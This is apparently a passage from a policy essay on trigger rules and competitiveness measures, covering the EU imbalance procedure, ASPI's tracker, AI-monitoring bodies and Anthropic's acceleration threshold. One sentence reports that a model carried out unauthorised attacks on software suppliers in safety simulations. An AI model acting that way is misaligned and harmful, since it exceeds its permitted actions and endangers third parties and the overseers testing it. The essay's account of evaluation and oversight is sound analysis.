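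Three months earlier, GAO's *Current Government Data Provide Limited Insight into Offshoring of Services* (2004) had reached a similar conclusion about services. Private forecasts filled the gap in government data, including one from the consultancy Forrester that 3.4 million service jobs would move offshore by 2015. The mass-layoff survey did not produce better figures, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics ended it in 2013 to save money.

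### A one-year network and a count of papers

The CHIPS and Science Act called for a national technology strategy, and the National Science Foundation paid a group of universities to work out how to inform it. The group's year-long pilot cost nearly $4 million, according to Hall's *New report identifies pathways to strengthen U.S. competitiveness in key technology areas* (2023). It ended with the National Network for Critical Technology Assessment's *Securing America's Future* (2023), which demonstrated ways to measure a country's capabilities in several technologies.

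The network's members had studied the fate of the Office of Technology Assessment and concluded that a successor would have to find questions policymakers couldn't already answer, then earn their trust over time. They also thought that few people could run such work, because it requires understanding both the research and the national problem. A one-year pilot can test methods, but it is too short to earn much trust or to observe a gradual trend.

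The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that receives much of its money from the Australian government, has lasted longer. Its Critical Technology Tracker covers 74 technologies. For each one, it counts how many of the most-cited 10% of papers each country produced over five years. Coughter reports that the United States led in 60 of the 64 technologies covered for 2003–07, and China in 57 of them for 2019–23.

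China led in 69 of the 74 technologies for 2021–25, up from 66 for 2020–24, according to the latest results in The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* (2026). The table shows how often other countries ranked in the top five.

| Country | Technologies in the top five, 2020–24 | Technologies in the top five, 2021–25 |
|---|---|---|
| India | 50 | 56 |
| United Kingdom | 48 | 40 |
| South Korea | 32 | 36 |
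| Germany | 30 | 27 |
| Italy | 14 | 16 |
| Japan | 4 | 3 |

ASPI rates 41 technologies as being at high risk of Chinese monopoly, up from 33. A technology gets this rating when one country publishes more than three times as many highly cited papers as its nearest rival and has at least eight of the ten leading institutions.

"Monopoly" is a misleading word for a lead in published papers, which anyone can read. ASPI says the tracker measures research effort and points to future strength, not present capability. Japan, for example, makes the top five in only three technologies, yet Japanese firms are among the world's main suppliers of industrial robots and chip-making materials. In the latest update, China also took the lead in research on natural language processing, the field behind chatbots, but the leading AI models are still American. Companies often keep their best work secret, so a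 count of papers misses much of it.

The tracker is better evidence of long-run change than of change in any one year. The two latest periods share four of their five years, which smooths out noise but delays recognition of a new trend. Rankings also exaggerate small movements, because a country can drop from fifth to sixth place by losing a handful of papers. The shift from American to Chinese leadership over two decades is much too large to explain this way. ASPI could test whether papers give early warning by checking whether countries that led in 2005 later gained market share in the same technologies.

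### Public bodies that monitor AI

Four public efforts now monitor AI in general, not counting trackers of its economic effects such as Stanford's. Two test models, and two review evidence from others.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 advanced models since November 2023. It shared most results only with officials and AI companies until it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which brings together two years of tests and describes how scores changed. For example, models completed about a tenth of apprentice-level hacking tasks in early 2024 and about half in 2025.

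Most of the UK AI Security Institute's other publications concern one model or one incident. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Running the same test on older models makes it possible to begin tracking a trend.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST and renamed in 2025, also mainly tests particular models. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks and found the American models ahead. This compares the two countries directly, but a single comparison can't show whether the gap is widening.

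The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain. The report summarises published research and includes no original testing. Its second full edition came out in February 2026.

The newest body is the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The members serve for three years, until February 2029, and the panel reports every year, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, and its first full report is due in 2027.

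| Body | Change over time or single models? | Non-public data |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Mostly single models, plus one trend report | Yes, with companies' consent |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Mostly single models | Yes, with companies' consent |
| International AI Safety Report | Change over time, from published research | Little |
| UN scientific panel | Change over time, from published research | Little |

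The bodies with the best access therefore mostly publish assessments of a single point in time, while those that describe trends depend on what others choose to release. The two institutes are also part of governments that want their own AI industries to succeed. The UN panel is more independent of any one country, but the government of the country where the leading developers are based voted against it.

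The UN panel's preliminary report warns that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it, according to beSpacific's *UN – Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks*. However, no government has to reply to the panel. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments not to wait, but he also said that what happens next is "up to all of us" (UN News, 2026).

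None of the four regularly publishes a measure of which countries are pulling ahead or falling behind in AI. The institutes could start cheaply by running a fixed set of private tests on the best American and Chinese models every six months and publishing the scores. They would need to add harder tests before the old ones became too easy, and run both sets on the same models for a while so that old and new scores could be compared.

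## Rules that require a response when a measure crosses a threshold

Better measures of a gap won't bring a response if nobody has to act on them. Under a trigger rule, policymakers commit in advance to a stated response when a measure crosses a set value. The rule can partly substitute for a focusing event, because someone has to act on a particular date even though nothing dramatic has happened.

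A trigger rule must specify the measure, the threshold, the body responsible and the response. Agreement is easiest before anyone knows whom the rule will hurt. In 1990, for example, Congress could have required the Commerce Department to publish options and their costs if the American share of chip-making capacity fell by more than 6% in five years. By 2003, chip firms, taxpayers and defence officials all knew what they stood to gain or lose from such a rule.

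Britain has a simple trigger rule that works. Since 1997, the governor of the Bank of England has had to write an open letter to the finance minister whenever inflation is more than one percentage point away from its target. The letter must explain why inflation missed the target and what the Bank will do about it. A letter costs almost nothing, so nobody has much reason to block it, while rules that require subsidies or fines meet more resistance.

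### The European Union's procedure

The EU made a much more ambitious attempt in 2011, when it created the Macroeconomic Imbalance Procedure. The financial crisis had exposed years of unsustainable borrowing and lost competitiveness in several member states. The founding law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1176/2011* (2011), is meant to help countries correct their policies "before divergences become entrenched", an idea close to lock-in.

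The procedure has five steps:

1. Each year the European Commission, the EU's executive, compares a scoreboard of indicators for every country with set thresholds and publishes an alert report.
2. The Commission carries out an in-depth review of each country that it thinks may have an imbalance.
3. If the review finds one, the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, can recommend changes in policy.
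4. If the imbalance is "excessive", the Council can open an excessive imbalance procedure, and the country has to submit a plan with a timetable.
5. A euro-area country that fails to act must make a deposit of 0.1% of its GDP, which becomes an annual fine if it fails again.

For a country with a GDP of €2 trillion, the deposit would be €2 billion. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1174/2011* (2011), the penalty takes effect unless a large majority of the other euro-area ministers vote against it within ten days, so ministers can't spare a country by failing to agree. But only this last step is automatic, because the earlier ones depend on the judgement of the Commission and the Council. The founding law forbids drawing conclusions from a "mechanical reading" of the scoreboard.

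### What the scoreboard measures

The Commission revised the scoreboard in 2024, which now has 13 headline indicators with thresholds and 23 auxiliary indicators without them. The table shows some of the changes, taken from the European Commission's *On the changes in the scoreboard of the Macroeconomic Imbalance Procedure* (2024).

| Indicator | Old threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world exports | −6% over five years | None |
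| Export performance against advanced economies | None | −3% over three years |
| Labour cost per unit of output, euro area | +9% over three years | +9% over three years |
| Inflation-adjusted exchange rate, euro area | ±5% over three years | ±3% over three years |
| House prices | +6% in a year, after inflation | +9% in a year, before inflation |
| Government debt | 60% of GDP | 60% of GDP |
| Labour productivity | None | None |

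The export thresholds refer to the percentage change in a country's share of world exports, so a fall from 10% to 9.4% reaches the −6% threshold.

The Commission set most thresholds at the edge of the worst quarter of past results. If the future resembles the past, a country will cross each threshold about a quarter of the time, whether or not it has a serious problem. With 13 unrelated indicators, it would cross at least one about 98% of the time (1 − 0.75¹³). The real indicators are related, so the true figure is lower, but this risk of false alarms is why the EU didn't want a single crossing to lead straight to a penalty.

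The old export rule also tended to flag many countries at once. In the Commission's revised figures, 19 of today's 27 members were past the −6% threshold in 2012, none were in 2017, and two, Germany and France, were in 2023. When 19 countries cross the threshold together, a minister can't tell from that alone which of them has a problem of its own.

The new export measure compares each country only with other advanced economies. The Commission expects it to be less volatile, and it should give fewer false alarms when poorer countries catch up. But it leaves out China, much as the Admiralty left the United States out of its count of rival fleets. If Chinese carmakers took business from all the advanced economies equally, none of them would cross the threshold.

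### Many warnings and no penalties

The European Court of Auditors' *Audit of the Macroeconomic Imbalance Procedure (MIP)* (2018) reports that the Commission made 67 yearly findings of an imbalance between 2012 and 2016, 16 of them excessive, but never asked the Council to open the excessive imbalance procedure. Six of the 12 countries with imbalances in 2012 were later found to have excessive ones.

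The auditors found that Commission staff gave clear and consistent technical advice about how serious each country's imbalances were. The final decision was political, and the Commission produced little evidence to explain why it had never proposed the procedure. Countries also carried out few of its recommendations in full. The auditors thought never using the procedure had weakened its credibility, though some people they consulted thought using it in a doubtful case would also weaken it.

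The Commission replied that it had first sought commitments from governments, backed by closer monitoring, and kept the procedure in reserve. It also noted that only about 10% of the national officials in the auditors' survey considered the system ineffective, but this is weak evidence because those officials represented the governments under review.

The number of scoreboard thresholds a country crossed was only weakly related to whether it got an in-depth review, partly because the Commission automatically reviewed every country that had had an imbalance the year before. It still seems to do this. For 2026, according to the Council of the European Union (2026), the Commission chose to review the seven countries that already had imbalances and decided that four others deserved attention but no review.

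The data also arrive late. The auditors criticised the scoreboard for using two-year-old figures. The European Commission's *Alert Mechanism Report 2026* (November 2025) used figures for 2024, although the Commission read them alongside newer forecasts.

In July 2026, the Council of the European Union's *Conclusions on the 2026 in-depth reviews under the macroeconomic imbalance procedure* (2026) cleared Greece, the Netherlands and Sweden of imbalances. The Council found that Italy, Hungary and Slovakia still had imbalances and that Romania's were still excessive. It called for using the excessive imbalance procedure "where appropriate", but did not open it against Romania.

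### Why it did not close the productivity gap

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published *The future of European competitiveness*, which the European Commission's president had requested a year earlier. The report put EU labour productivity at 22% of the American level in 1945, 95% in 1995 and less than 80% by the 2020s. It attributed the decline mainly to Europe's weakness in digital technology. Excluding the technology sector, productivity grew at about the same rate in the EU and the United States over the previous 20 years. Draghi called for at least €750 billion a year in extra investment.

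The procedure had been running for more than a decade by then. Its legal definition of an imbalance is broad enough to cover a productivity gap, and the law requires the Commission to pay close attention to productivity. But the scoreboard shows only how much each country's productivity changed in the latest year, with no threshold and no comparison with the United States. A country whose productivity grows by 1% a year therefore has the same figure on the scoreboard every year, even if it falls further behind the United States.

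The procedure also deals with countries one at a time, even though much of the EU shared the slowdown. The Commission makes recommendations for the euro area as a whole, but the auditors noted that no EU body is formally responsible for carrying them out.

Even a threshold for relative productivity would have had to be set carefully. If the decline since 2000 was steady, the OECD figures given earlier imply that the EU lost about 0.8% of its relative productivity each year, or 3.7% every five years. A threshold of a 6% loss over five years would never have triggered an alarm.

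A limit of 3% would have been more sensitive. Suppose the difference in growth between the two economies varies by 1.4 points a year, as in the earlier example of two equally noisy economies. Five-year changes would vary by about 3.1%. The 3% limit would detect the decline in roughly 59% of five-year periods, but would also give a false alarm in about 17% of periods if Europe were keeping up.

An alarm would have added little to what European leaders already knew. In March 2000, at a summit in Lisbon, they set out to make the EU the world's most competitive knowledge-based economy by 2010. A 2004 review for the Commission and the national governments found progress disappointing. The delay was therefore mostly in deciding on and carrying out reforms, so a trigger rule could have shortened it only by forcing governments to respond.

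### Testing the rule on American chip factories

The EU's old export rule can be applied to the American share of chip-making capacity. The industry published figures for only 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2020, so the table estimates the years between by linear interpolation.

| Year | US share | Share five years earlier | Change | Past −6%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 28.0% (estimate) | 37.0% | −24% | Yes |
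| 2000 | 19.0% | 28.0% (estimate) | −32% | Yes |
| 2005 | 16.0% (estimate) | 19.0% | −16% | Yes |
| 2010 | 13.0% | 16.0% (estimate) | −19% | Yes |
| 2014 | 12.6% (estimate) | 13.6% (estimate) | −7% | Yes |
| 2015 | 12.5% (estimate) | 13.0% | −4% | No |
| 2020 | 12.0% | 12.5% (estimate) | −4% | No |

The rule would have triggered an alarm in 1995, the first year that could be compared with a figure from five years earlier. If the data took two years to arrive, officials would have had a warning in 1997, six years before Lieberman's speech. The alarms come in the same years if we assume a constant percentage decline between the published dates instead of a straight line.

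This early warning depends on the doubtful figure for 1990. If the data started in 2000, the first alarm would have been for 2005, the year the Defense Science Board published its own warning. Officials would have received the alarm even later.

The alarm would also have stopped in 2015, five years before members of Congress introduced the bill that became the CHIPS and Science Act. The baseline of a five-year window moves forward each year, so once a country has lost most of its share, any further loss is likely to be too small to set off the alarm. A second threshold, based on the level of the share, would fix this. By the same estimates, the American share fell below 15% around 2007 and stayed there.

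The test uses a single industry that people already know declined, so it doesn't prove that the 6% rule is a good one. The American share of all world manufacturing was also falling, by about 10% every five years, so an American industry whose share fell only at that average rate would have set off the alarm too. A fair test would run the rule on a hundred industries and count how many alarms came before a loss that mattered. Under the decision rule given earlier, an alarm could justify a cheap study even if false alarms were frequent, but it would seldom justify a subsidy.

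### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

Some AI developers have written trigger rules for themselves. The research threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, mentioned earlier, is met if the company observes or expects a twofold acceleration. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for a planned sale of shares, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, and said it had not observed the acceleration from its current models.

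A rule that responds to forecasts as well as measurements is sensible when safeguards take time to build. Suppose AI makes research 1.4 times as fast today, this multiple rises by 0.1 a month, and new safeguards take six months to build. A company that waits until it observes a multiple of 2 starts work in month 6 and finishes in month 12, when the multiple is 2.6. If it acts on a six-month forecast instead, it starts today and finishes as the multiple reaches 2. However, outsiders can't check a forecast as easily as a measurement.

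On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities.

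Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, so this was a costly response without a focusing event. It isn't clear how much of the response the threshold required. Its effect may also be small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

### Who sets, checks and rewrites the rule

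A trigger rule is weaker when the people it binds also control it.

| | Bank of England letter | EU procedure | Anthropic's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the value | Finance ministry | Commission | Anthropic |
| Who produces the figures | National statistics office | Mostly national and EU statisticians | Anthropic |
| Who decides whether to respond | Nobody, the letter is compulsory | Commission and Council | Anthropic |
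| Who can rewrite the rule | Finance ministry | Commission, for the thresholds | Anthropic |

Anthropic let METR examine its rate of progress but controlled what METR could publish. The share sale adds another check, because American investors can sue over false statements in the filing. It also gives the company mixed motives, since admitting that it has met the threshold may bring costs and delays, but investors may like to hear that its research is about to speed up.

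Policymakers can use the power to rewrite a rule to make it stricter. When the Commission applied its new scoreboard to 2022 data, the number of countries past the exchange-rate thresholds rose from 4 to 11, and the number past the house-price threshold rose from 1 to 16. The highest quarter of household debt levels began at 53% of GDP in data up to 2007 and at 61% in data up to 2022. The Commission set the household-debt threshold at 55%, partly to keep the high debts that followed the crisis from raising it.

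### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Sometimes people falsify the figures. In 2015 the Council fined Spain €18.9 million because the regional government of Valencia had misreported its health spending. It did so under a law against manipulating debt and deficit statistics, a companion to the imbalance procedure.

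More often, people improve the measure honestly without improving what it is meant to track. If Congress had promised to keep the American share of chip-making capacity above 15%, the cheapest way to do so would probably have been to subsidise plants for older chips. The total share would have stayed above 15% while leading-edge production kept moving to Taiwan. A separate threshold for leading-edge capacity would make this harder.

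An AI company could likewise stay below a threshold by choosing a favourable test. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration fell on both sides of 2, depending on the method, so the choice of method could decide whether the company had crossed a threshold of 2. Regulators could reduce this problem by fixing the method in advance and having an outside body run some tests in secret. They could also require a year's notice of any change to the rule, with results under both the old and new versions published during that year.
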